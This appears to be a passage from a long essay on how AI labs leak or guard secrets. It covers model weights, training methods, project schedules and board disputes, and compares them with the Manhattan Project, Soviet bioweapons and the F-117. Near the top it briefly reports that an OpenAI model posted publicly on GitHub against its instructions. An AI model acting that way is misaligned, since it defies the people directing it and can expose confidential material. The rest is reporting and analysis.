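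The files did not contain Claude's weights, and code for a harness does not show how Anthropic trained the model. Competitors probably received less than the blueprint VentureBeat thought they had. Customers run Claude Code on their own computers, so rivals already had the compressed version and could have worked out a good deal from it. OpenAI and Google had also published the code of their own command-line coding tools in 2025, so neither seems to have thought a harness worth hiding. The test results may have been more sensitive, since they showed competitors what Anthropic was struggling with.

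AI models can now make such mistakes themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had posted publicly on GitHub against its instructions.

### Mercor

Labs buy some of their training material from outside companies. Mercor, one of the largest, hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write tasks, answers and grading rules for AI models. Its customers have included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. An order can therefore reveal which abilities a lab is working on and how the lab tries to teach them.

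In March 2026 hackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source tool that connects programs to AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. A criminal group called Lapsus$ claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code, and published samples. Mercor did not answer specific questions about the claim.

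The group allegedly asked $1 million for a copy, without promising to sell to only one buyer. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* compares this with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day. If the files contained much of the labs' data, the price was far too low, but it could mean that they contained mostly contractors' profiles and interviews. Kannegieter acknowledges that nobody outside knows how much training data or how many secrets about the labs' methods the files contained.

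Meta paused its contracts with Mercor within days, reportedly because it feared for its own secrets. By July, Mercor was in talks at a $20 billion valuation, double its earlier one (Dina, 2026, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*). Investors apparently did not expect the breach to drive most customers away. In October, another attacker used LiteLLM to distribute password-stealing code, with a key that the project had accidentally exposed in May. The project had noticed the exposure and removed the file containing the key, but had not cancelled the key itself (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*).

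Chinese labs also buy a good deal of similar know-how. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* estimates that American data companies sell them roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data. Some of it is training environments, which are simulated programs or websites where a model can practise a task, with rules for grading its attempts. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. These sales are not leaks if the seller owns what it sells, but a supplier that works for many labs will learn what good training material looks like and can use that experience for its next customer.

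URENCO's centrifuge designs also leaked through a subcontractor, but the governments behind URENCO could at least decide who bought its centrifuges.

### What was inside GPT-4

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware and training data when it released the model in March 2023, citing competition and safety. On 10 July the research firm SemiAnalysis published figures for nearly all of them. It described GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a design that makes a very large model cheaper to run by using only a few of its many sub-networks for each token.

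| Part of the design | SemiAnalysis's figure |
|---|---|
| Expert sub-networks | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Shared parameters | About 55 billion |
| Experts used for each token | 2 |
| Training data | About 13 trillion tokens |
| Hardware | About 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days |

The figures are consistent with each other. Sixteen experts and the shared part come to about 1.8 trillion parameters, of which the model uses 2 × 111 + 55 = 277 billion for each token. The formula for training compute gives 6 × 277 billion × 13 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. An A100 can do at most 312 trillion operations a second. At about a third of that speed, which is realistic for a big training run, 25,000 chips would need about 95 days. Whoever supplied the numbers understood the subject, but could have calculated some of them from the others.

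OpenAI has never confirmed the figures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2024 that OpenAI's most advanced model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia had supplied the chips, so he may have known the number, or he may have repeated what people in the industry had already read. A few weeks before the article, the programmer George Hotz had said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, which gives almost the same total with a different design. The total is probably about right, but the details are less certain.

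SemiAnalysis did not name its sources, so it is unclear how much came from insiders and how much from inference. No one has shown a link between the article and the forum breach earlier that year. Google researchers had already described large mixtures of experts in 2017, but rivals learned from the article that OpenAI had apparently relied on the design for its best model. Mistral and DeepSeek both released mixtures of experts within about six months, though neither needed the article to do so.

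### Access inside the labs

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. OpenAI stored most of its code in a single repository, or monorepo, and kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them.

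OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. It said the monorepo contains only part of its code and does not include the critical details of its models or their weights. This narrows the former employees' claim but does not contradict it. An intruder in the monorepo might not find the training method for OpenAI's best model, but could still learn a lot about what the company was building and how.

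OpenAI had already begun to limit access. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had reduced the number of people who could see new algorithms and had blocked its systems from connecting to the internet without approval. While developing o1, employees had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared part of the office, a rule similar to the compartmentation Groves imposed on the Manhattan Project.

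In 2026 OpenAI went further, mainly because of what its own models could do. After the break-in at Hugging Face, its president, Greg Brockman, admitted that the company had underestimated its models. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman describes a plan that includes using models to help secure the company's code. More than 250 people took part in an internal security sprint across hundreds of systems, according to OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing*. In August the company reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security, according to one of Reuters' sources. It also rebuilt its research network so that one compromised program could not by itself give access to the internet or to internal systems, SecurityWeek reported.

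In November OpenAI announced another sprint, with help from Cathedral Systems, the company that said it had broken into Anthropic. OpenAI also raised its largest reward for reporting a security flaw to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026). These are serious efforts, but outsiders have only OpenAI's account of how well they work.

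Tighter access can also slow research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because the competition is so intense. Labs inherited their habit of open discussion from universities, and some of their researchers would probably leave if they could no longer see one another's work. Oppenheimer made a similar argument for his weekly colloquium, although his scientists couldn't move to a competitor.

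### Researchers who change jobs

Researchers who leave a lab take everything they remember with them. California, where most American frontier labs are based, has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since the nineteenth century, so researchers can join a rival immediately. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired several researchers who had contributed to o1, less than a year after OpenAI released it.

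The law lets employees use their general skill in a new job but not a former employer's trade secrets. This rule works fairly well for files but badly for what people remember. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer whom it accused of copying confidential material about Grok before taking a job at OpenAI. But if a researcher remembers that an approach failed at one lab and so doesn't waste a year on it at the next, nobody could prove why. This is a leak by the broad definition, because the secret has reached someone unauthorised to have it, but neither employer may ever count it as one.

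Weapons programs are much better at controlling the movement of staff to rivals. An American bomb designer can't resign and join China's program. The nearest case is the British scientists who went home from Los Alamos, where they had worked as allies. States can also require their weapons designers to be citizens, whereas American law generally forbids companies like OpenAI from rejecting applicants because of their nationality.

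### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI hid most of this reasoning from users and did not publish the training recipe. It said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and is trained to favor those that earn a reward, and it published graphs showing that o1's scores rose with more training and with more time spent reasoning. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said publicly that o1 was a single model and not a system of several parts.

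DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days after OpenAI previewed o1. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI's preview, DeepSeek published the weights of the finished model, R1, with a paper on how it was trained. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 solved 79.8 per cent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, and the full version of o1 solved 79.2 per cent.

The core of DeepSeek's method is simple. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program checks which are right. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, training uses the score

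Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all r) / (standard deviation of all r)

and makes answers with a positive score more likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. In one experiment DeepSeek trained a model in this way without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. Its result on the competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent.

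DeepSeek had published this way of scoring answers in February 2024, seven months before o1. Its paper on R1 also described two more elaborate approaches that had not worked: having the model search through a tree of possible steps, and having a second model grade every step. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 depended on a method like these. Brown's remark hinted that it might not, and a lab that took the hint could have saved a lot of work.

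Other labs reached similar results at about the same time. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, Google did so in December, and Moonshot AI announced one on the same day as R1. Within weeks of DeepSeek's paper, outside groups reproduced the basic effect with small models. It seems much more likely that the labs rediscovered the method independently, helped by knowing that OpenAI had succeeded, than that several of them stole it.

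In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that Chinese developers were distilling its models, which means training their own models on the answers. According to press reports, Microsoft's security staff had seen people they linked to DeepSeek extract large amounts of data from OpenAI's service in the autumn of 2024. Neither company published the evidence, and DeepSeek later denied training R1 on examples of reasoning from OpenAI. Even if the allegations are true, the answers would have given DeepSeek training material but not OpenAI's training methods. No one has shown publicly that DeepSeek learned from a leak how o1 worked.

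### Aschenbrenner's warning

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo in 2023 titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. After the forum breach, he shared the memo with some board members. OpenAI dismissed him in the spring of 2024, saying that he had leaked information and that his security concerns were not the reason. He considered the dismissal political.

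That June he made the argument publicly in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that a foreign intelligence service could easily obtain the labs' methods because thousands of people had access to them and the labs did little to vet employees or separate projects. He thought methods mattered more than weights for the time being, since a stolen breakthrough could be worth as much as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. He predicted that the most important breakthroughs would leak from the labs to China within one to two years.

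Later evidence largely supports him on how exposed the labs were. Reuters' sources described the wide access he had complained about, and Hacktron's three researchers got into the monorepo with the help of a model that was publicly available or nearly so. If a small company could do this, a state agency could too. Google, which has far more security experience than most labs, noticed Ding's uploads only after he had stopped making them.

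His prediction that the breakthroughs would leak has much less support. By late November 2026, more than two years after the essays, no one had publicly documented a foreign state obtaining a frontier lab's training recipe. As with stolen weights, the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened, especially since a rival's model does not show where its recipe came from. Chinese models have also stayed behind the best American ones in most respects, but Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips, which could explain the gap even if they had every American method.

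R1 is a bigger problem for the argument. Training models to reason was probably the most important new method of the period he wrote about, and Chinese labs had a version within months, apparently without spying. Better security would not have stopped that. It might still protect the details that make a method work at the largest scale, and it would certainly protect the weights. His practical advice can therefore be sound even if he overestimated how long security could keep an idea secret.

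### Method secrets and bomb designs

Training methods at AI labs go out of date much faster than bomb designs. The implosion bomb of 1945 would still work today, but a training recipe from 2022 would produce a model too weak to sell.

There is a rough way to estimate how long a method secret should be worth having. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If a secret lets its owner do the same with k times less computing power, the rest of the field should catch up after

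L = 8 × log₂ k months.

A secret that halves the cost of training gives a lab an eight-month lead. The tenfold advantage Aschenbrenner had in mind would give it about 27 months. The estimate is based on an earlier generation of models and assumes that rivals progress at the average speed. Rivals caught up with o1 much sooner because OpenAI had shown them which approach to pursue.

| Method | First success | Next success | Interval |
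|---|---|---|---|
| Implosion bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949, with stolen documents | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI, September 2024 | DeepSeek, January 2025 | 4 months |

The comparison makes the secrets seem more different than they are. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium before it could test anything, whereas DeepSeek already had its chips and a strong model to start from. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model in a few days, while a bomb designer had to wait for a test that might use a large part of the year's supply of plutonium.

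Tacit knowledge matters in both AI and weapons development. Long training runs fail in ways that no paper describes, and experienced engineers learn to recognise the signs. This is one reason labs pay so much to hire people instead of just reading what they have published, and why Ding's 2,000 pages might have been less useful than his investors hoped.

Computing power limits who can use a training method, much as plutonium limits who can use a bomb design. DeepSeek reported that the reasoning training for R1 cost $294,000, but it started from a model whose final training run had cost about $5.6 million in chip time. The $5.6 million excluded earlier experiments, staff and the price of the chips. Anyone could read the R1 paper the day it appeared, but few organisations had the hardware, the starting model and the people to repeat the work at full size.

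## Keeping a project's existence and schedule secret

Unlike a training recipe, news that a lab will release a new model next month is useful to almost anyone. Competitors can bring forward their own releases, and customers can put off a purchase.

This kind of secret covers whether a project exists, what its goal is and when it will deliver. It contains so little information that an insider can give it away in one sentence. Whether a project exists is a yes-or-no question, so the answer takes one bit. Naming a release month within the next two years takes fewer than five bits (log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6), while a terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits.

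Knowing that a weapons project exists can help a rival even if it reveals nothing about how to build the weapon. A German physicist who learned in 1943 that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb would have known no more about making plutonium, but he would have had a strong argument for more money. This is one reason Groves wanted to hide the project's existence as well as its methods.

### Silence in the physics journals

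The bomb project grew out of a public discovery. Chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, and physicists everywhere could read about it within weeks. In the spring of 1939, refugee physicists in the United States tried to persuade their colleagues to stop publishing on fission. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account now known as the Smyth Report, leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France refused. Papers kept appearing for about another year. The National Counterintelligence Center recounts that in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that got most American scientists to withhold sensitive work.

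This voluntary censorship kept important results out of print. The papers on the discovery of plutonium did not appear until the April 1946 issue of *Physical Review*, according to APS News (2024).

Anyone who followed the journals could see that something was missing, though. A wartime note in TIME reported that *Physical Review* now came out once a month instead of twice because so little new research wasn't secret. According to Restricted Data, many publications noticed that American scientists had gone quiet about fission, including the popular magazine *PIC* in 1941.

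The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov also noticed that recent American, British and German journals contained nothing about fission, and he wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. He had correctly inferred that scientists in those countries were working on something secret, and he urged Stalin to act, according to Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*. Flyorov also complained that the official responsible for science had ignored his earlier letters.

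It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter mattered. Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb, thought it might have played some role. That November Stalin asked four senior scientists whether anyone could develop an atomic bomb in the next few years. They confirmed that the work was important, and Stalin started a project under Kurchatov. By then Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports from Britain for about a year, and these probably mattered more than one physicist's inference. But Flyorov had worked out without spies that there were results to hide, because others were hiding them so thoroughly.

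### Wartime press censorship

The US Office of Censorship ran a voluntary system for newspapers and radio. It gave editors long lists of topics to avoid but could only rebuke those who ignored them (Wellerstein 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*). On 28 June 1943 the office's director, Byron Price, asked editors not to mention the production or use of atomic energy, atom smashing or anything equivalent (Atomic Heritage Foundation, *Media Censorship*). The drawback was that every editor who read the request learned that the government cared about atomic energy in the middle of a war.

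At Hanford, the site in Washington state that produced plutonium, Colonel Franklin Matthias agreed with the newspapers that they would write nothing about the site and he would give them the story once it became public. He later said he had kept his promise on the day of the first bombing.

The system's worst failure came on 13 March 1944, when the *Cleveland Press* published an article called "Forbidden City". Its columnist Jack Raper had heard about Los Alamos on holiday in New Mexico. He put it on the wrong side of Santa Fe, but he named Oppenheimer as the man in charge, guessed the population at 5,000 to 6,000 and described armed guards at the gate. He also repeated stories of tremendous explosions, and of mechanics who each made only part of a device. Local people had told him that Oppenheimer was working on poison gas, explosives or a beam that could stop aircraft engines, but none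 of their guesses was an atomic bomb.

A spy who knew some physics could have inferred a good deal from the article, so Wellerstein ranks it as the worst of the project's leaks. The head of security at Los Alamos doubted that he could have prevented it. Thousands of local construction workers had been on the site, and Raper had probably combined their gossip with Oppenheimer's entry in *Who's Who*. Groves stopped other papers from picking up the story, and the Office of Censorship stopped *Time* from running a follow-up on atom smashing. Groves also considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

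Germany and Japan seem not to have acted on the article. Wellerstein attributes this partly to luck. The rumours probably helped too, because a reader could not tell the real explosions from the imaginary beam, and no official would confirm either.

Army officers also pursued much smaller disclosures. After the University of Chicago's student newspaper printed a profile of Arthur Compton, two intelligence officers told its editor, Abe Krash, that he had broken the rules. Krash later called this "kind of preposterous", because anyone who had lunch in the university's dining hall could see Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard there.

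The Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of the American public for about three years. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about it as Vice President and got his first full briefing in April 1945, after Roosevelt's death. Stalin already knew about the atomic bomb when Truman told him that July that the United States had a new weapon of unusual force.

### The Smyth Report

The US government ended this secrecy deliberately when Truman announced the atomic bomb on 6 August 1945. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, Americans learned that their government had secretly built an organisation comparable in size to the country's car industry.

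Officials had begun planning in early 1944 what they would say publicly. They expected that releasing some information would make it easier to protect the rest, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, from the US Energy Department's scientific information office (OSTI). Groves commissioned the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth to write a history, which the War Department published six days after the bombing of Hiroshima. In the foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission would face severe penalties under the Espionage Act.

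*Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) uses Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer to reconstruct what was cut from the report. Smyth had planned to write a full account and then remove the secrets. The final version left out implosion entirely and gave two paragraphs to Hanford, which had consumed a fifth of the project's resources. Groves also wanted to remove the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, because the average scientist could not do this work without materials that were hard to get. Basic nuclear physics could stay. The censors thus released roughly what other scientists could discover for themselves and withheld practical knowledge that others could not easily reproduce.

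The only addition Groves asked for was more names. He feared that scientists who felt overlooked would give away secrets while claiming credit after the war.

The report was an authorised disclosure of the project's existence that was meant to keep its methods secret, and it mostly did. But one sentence in the first edition revealed that fission products had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. Somebody deleted it from the Princeton University Press edition. According to Restricted Data, the Russian translation claimed to follow the Princeton edition but included the sentence word for word. A Soviet reader had evidently compared the two editions and could tell from the deletion that the Americans regretted publishing the sentence.

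### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union had to hide its biological weapons program completely, because it had signed the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons. From the mid-1970s it built up a research organisation, Biopreparat, under the pretence that the work was civilian, according to the National Security Archive. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes nearly 50 institutes and factories that worked on the weapons under the cover of Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the ministries of health and agriculture, plus five military sites. A deputy director who defected in 1992 said that Biopreparat alone had about 32,000 employees.

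The cover was good because a factory that grows bacteria for weapons needs much the same equipment as one that makes vaccines. The two can look alike from outside or in a satellite photograph.

In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The CIA suspected an accident at the facility, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted for years. Western governments had good reason to think the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, but they had very little idea of its size.

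American and British intelligence learned the size of the Soviet biological weapons program in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed a program ten times larger than either had estimated. The figure is obviously rounded, but later defectors broadly supported his account.

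For about three years after Pasechnik defected, the public knew less about the program partly because Western governments were also keeping it secret. Britain and the United States protested in Moscow in May 1990 but did so privately, probably to avoid embarrassing Mikhail Gorbachev during arms control talks. The British press did not name Pasechnik until The Spectator (1993) did so that January. By then Russia's deputy foreign minister was calling the program "one of the best guarded secrets of the old Soviet Union".

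Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn about decisions at the top, so even senior defectors could say more about what their institutes did than about why the Soviet leadership had wanted them.

### The F-117

The US Air Force kept the F-117 officially secret from its first flight in June 1981 until November 1988, but the press knew for most of that time that something like it was flying. In August 1980, after several press reports, Defense Secretary Harold Brown had confirmed that the United States was developing aircraft that radar could hardly detect, though he gave no details of any particular aircraft. Critics accused the Carter administration of leaking the news to help its election campaign.

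The squadron's base at Tonopah, Nevada, was far from any large town. Pilots lived near Las Vegas, flew in for the working week and officially belonged to a unit that tested equipment on the A-7, an ordinary attack aircraft. On 11 July 1986 an F-117 crashed in a national forest in California and killed its pilot. Armed guards closed off the area. Newspapers reported that the wreck was probably a secret stealth fighter, but the Air Force would not say what had crashed.

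That same year a toy company sold a plastic kit of the aircraft under the name F-19. Ron Wyden, then a member of the House, complained that he was not allowed to see an aircraft that anyone could buy as a model. But the kit had the wrong number, and it had smooth curves where the real aircraft had flat panels. The speculation had revealed the aircraft's existence and part of its purpose, but not its design.

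In 1988 the Pentagon released one blurred photograph of the F-117 stealth fighter and gave its correct name. The Air Force wanted to fly the aircraft in daylight and use it alongside other units, so it could not have kept the plane secret much longer anyway.

### Why states could wait

Remote sites helped at Los Alamos and Tonopah, but they can't be essential, since Biopreparat had institutes in major cities. A convincing cover organisation can hide a project too. Control of the press mattered more. American editors mostly cooperated during the war, and Soviet editors had no choice.

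States could also limit how many people knew what a project was for. Suppose that each person who knows has a probability p of telling the press in a given year. If n people know and act independently, the chance of at least one disclosure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking it, a purely invented figure, the chance of at least one leak is about 73 per cent when 130,000 people know and 1 per cent when 1,000 do. This is a good argument for compartmentation, although real people influence one another and don't all have the same reasons to talk.

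The labs' record looks odd by the same calculation. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, well under 1 per cent of the Manhattan Project's workforce, so it should have found it easier to keep a project secret. Either its employees were much more likely to talk, or the number of insiders is not the main cause of leaks.

AI labs are probably both less able and less willing to keep a project secret than the weapons programs were. Few lab employees risk prison for talking to a reporter, and many have friends at rival companies. A lab also has customers and investors who need to hear about its next product before they commit their money. The weapons programs had no customers or investors, and a few members of Congress could approve the bomb's budget in private.

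### Q*

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Reuters reported that the company had a project called Q*. Its sources said that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal to warn of a powerful discovery. One source said Q* could solve certain mathematical problems, but only at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received such a letter.

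OpenAI declined to comment. One of Reuters' sources said the company had acknowledged the project in a message to staff, but a spokesperson said the message had alerted employees to the press stories without confirming anything. A week later, Altman called the matter an "unfortunate leak" in an interview, which came close to confirming it.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had renamed the Q* project Strawberry and that it concerned reasoning. OpenAI released the resulting product, a preview of o1, in September, 295 days after the first report on Q* revealed the project's existence.

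Rivals seem to have learned little about the method. Many outsiders guessed from the name that OpenAI had combined Q-learning, a technique for learning from rewards, with A*, a classic algorithm for searching through paths. A lab that acted on this guess might have spent months on search, which DeepSeek tried without success. The news that OpenAI was making progress on mathematics was more useful, but most large labs were already working on mathematics.

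### Anthropic's unpublished files

On 26 March 2026 the existence of Claude Mythos, an unreleased Anthropic model, leaked through the company's own website. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone who knew how to request them could read them, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*. Many were unused banners and logos, but one was a draft announcement that described the model as far more powerful than any earlier Anthropic model.

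Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* that Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had each found the material. The draft also named a new tier of models, Capybara, above Anthropic's existing Opus tier. It said that training was complete and that the model was expensive to run. It also warned of cyberattacks and outlined the limited release that became Project Glasswing. Another file described a retreat at an English manor where the heads of large European companies would try unreleased Claude features.

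The leak came from a default setting in Anthropic's content management system, which made uploaded files public unless someone marked them private. Such a system stores text and pictures, and a separate program turns them into web pages. Visitors to the website saw only the finished pages, but anyone could get the public files by requesting them directly from the storage system.

iter.ca's *How the Claude Mythos leak happened*, an outsider's reconstruction, adds that someone had created and last edited the draft on 13 March. It may therefore have been readable for almost two weeks before reporters heard of it. After Anthropic deleted the draft, the site's author could still retrieve it, because the system kept old versions. The author emailed Anthropic at ten that evening, got a reply nine minutes later and found the gap closed by morning. Anthropic has not published a technical account of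 its own, but this one fits what Fortune's experts found.

Anthropic blamed "human error" in the system's configuration and said that its AI tools had played no part. It described the files as early drafts and said they did not involve customer data, its AI systems, core infrastructure or security architecture. The announcement was further along than "early drafts" suggests, since it already had headings and a publication date. But there is no sign that the files contained weights or training methods, and they did not give anyone access to Mythos. The people who later used the model without permission did so through a contractor's access.

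The company confirmed the same day that it was testing the model and called it "a step change". It officially announced the model on 7 April, so the exposure revealed it 12 days early.

| Project | Officially secret | Who knew earlier | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942 to August 1945 | Soviet intelligence, some members of Congress | Truman's announcement |
| Soviet biological program | Mid-1970s to 1992 | Western governments, which suspected it by 1979 and learned its scale in 1989 | Defections, then Russian admissions |
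| F-117 | 1981 to November 1988 | The press, in outline | Pentagon announcement |
| Q*, apparently later o1 | Unknown start to September 2024 | The press, from November 2023 | OpenAI's release |
| Claude Mythos | Unknown start to March 2026 | Early testers | Accidental exposure |

### Why labs disclose so early

Labs tell many outsiders about a model before they release it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that testing with a small group of early customers was standard practice in the industry. Any tester can talk about the model, and so could the chief executives who would have learned about it at the planned retreat.

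Business partners also need to know the schedule. On 9 March 2023 an executive at Microsoft Germany told an audience that GPT-4 would arrive the following week, and OpenAI released it on 14 March. In August 2025 GitHub, which Microsoft owns, published a post describing GPT-5 hours before OpenAI launched it. Suppliers of chips and training data can often guess from the size and timing of an order that a new model is coming.

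Investors and job candidates want to know what a lab is working on. OpenAI closed a $6.6 billion funding round less than three weeks after it previewed o1. It would have been strange to ask for that much money while hiding the company's most important advance. Researchers with several offers will also want some idea of what they would work on, and those who turn a job down remember what they heard.

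A lab can still keep a finished model unannounced. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and did not announce it for seven months, though many people expected a GPT-4 and some had already tried it. Outsiders usually know that a lab is training its next model, so hiding a project's existence is less valuable to a lab than to a weapons program. Outsiders want to know how good the model is and when they can use it.

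For the same reason, a rival would have trouble repeating Flyorov's inference today. Labs now withhold so much that one more missing paper reveals little. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, for example, that Google DeepMind had begun to hold back some strategically important papers for six months.

### Whether labs plant leaks

Some leaks may be deliberate, because publicity can greatly help a lab. Labs certainly make some authorised disclosures look like mysteries, as OpenAI did in 2024. In April an unlabelled model called gpt2-chatbot appeared on a public site where people compare chatbots, and Altman posted that he had a soft spot for gpt2. In May an OpenAI researcher confirmed that a version of GPT-4o had been on the site under a very similar name. In August, after the press had reported on Strawberry, Altman posted a photograph of strawberries.

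The Mythos exposure has some of the same features. The draft praised the model extravagantly, and its warnings about cyberattacks also advertised the model's capabilities. Anthropic's confirmation was almost as flattering, and the launch came soon afterwards. The investigation at iter.ca began because it wasn't obvious that the leak was real.

The evidence for an accident is much stronger. Thousands of files were exposed, when a company planting a story would need only one. Such a company would also have no reason to include details of a private customer event or an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The faulty settings explain how the files got out, and Anthropic closed a second gap that had attracted no publicity. Five days later it published Claude Code's source by mistake, which suggests carelessness more than a planned campaign.

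The Q* story is harder to judge because it came from people whose motives are unknown. It made OpenAI look close to a breakthrough while employees were hoping to sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion. But it also suggested the board might have had a serious reason to dismiss Altman, just as he was returning to his job, so his side had little to gain from it. Most likely somebody involved in the dispute spoke without the company's approval.

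## Internal disputes, memos and board crises

The Q* story was one of many leaks in the week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Newspapers also reported who had fallen out with whom, who was threatening to resign and who might take over. None of this would have helped a rival train a model.

Internal deliberation means what an organisation's leaders and staff argue about, decide and fear. Outsiders can understand it without technical skill, and insiders can have a reason to leak it, because someone who is losing an argument in private may do better in public.

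### OpenAI's board crisis in the press

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave no examples. Four of its six members had voted to remove him: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

By Saturday reporters had a memo in which the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances, safety or security. On Monday they had a letter in which employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who had changed his mind. On Tuesday the New York Times reported that Altman and Toner had quarrelled over a paper she co-wrote that compared OpenAI's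 caution unfavourably with Anthropic's. That night OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board.

Reporters covered the struggle almost hour by hour but explained its causes poorly, and readers didn't learn what Altman was supposed to have hidden from the board. The directors said almost nothing in public, so most of the sources were probably people who wanted him back.

Some of that came out over the next eighteen months. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which had examined more than 30,000 documents. The lawyers attributed Altman's firing to a breakdown in trust and found that his conduct had not required it. OpenAI never released the full report, so the public has only the company's summary. In May Toner said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told it he owned the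 company's start-up fund.

Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* both came out in May 2025. Hagey described how Sutskever and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, had collected evidence against Altman, much of it screenshots of Murati's messages. Altman reportedly told Murati that the legal department had excused a new model from a safety review, but the company's top lawyer then told her that he had said no such thing. Hao found similar complaints and traced them to earlier quarrels, including the one that led to Anthropic's founding. Both authors relied heavily on people with reasons to defend their own actions, but they had more time to check these accounts against each other than reporters did in the first week.

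### The same events under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018, sued the company in 2024 for abandoning its charitable purpose. His lawsuit produced the first sworn accounts of the dismissal.

On 1 October 2025 Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition, and the transcript became public about a month later. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors, which opened with the accusation that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged that most of the screenshots in it came from Murati and that he had not checked some of the stories with the people involved. He also described talks, at which he was present as a director, on the day after the dismissal about merging OpenAI with Anthropic and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. The press had already reported an approach to Anthropic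 in 2023.

Sutskever feared the memo would leak, so he sent it in a form that deleted itself. A copy survived, and two years later lawyers questioned him about it line by line.

In January 2026 the court also unsealed notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had written to himself in 2017. They included his doubts about whether it would be right to turn the organisation into a company without Musk. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the notes out of context. During the trial that spring, Field and Lopatto (2026) reported from the courtroom that Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said the committee had twice formally requested delays to model releases.

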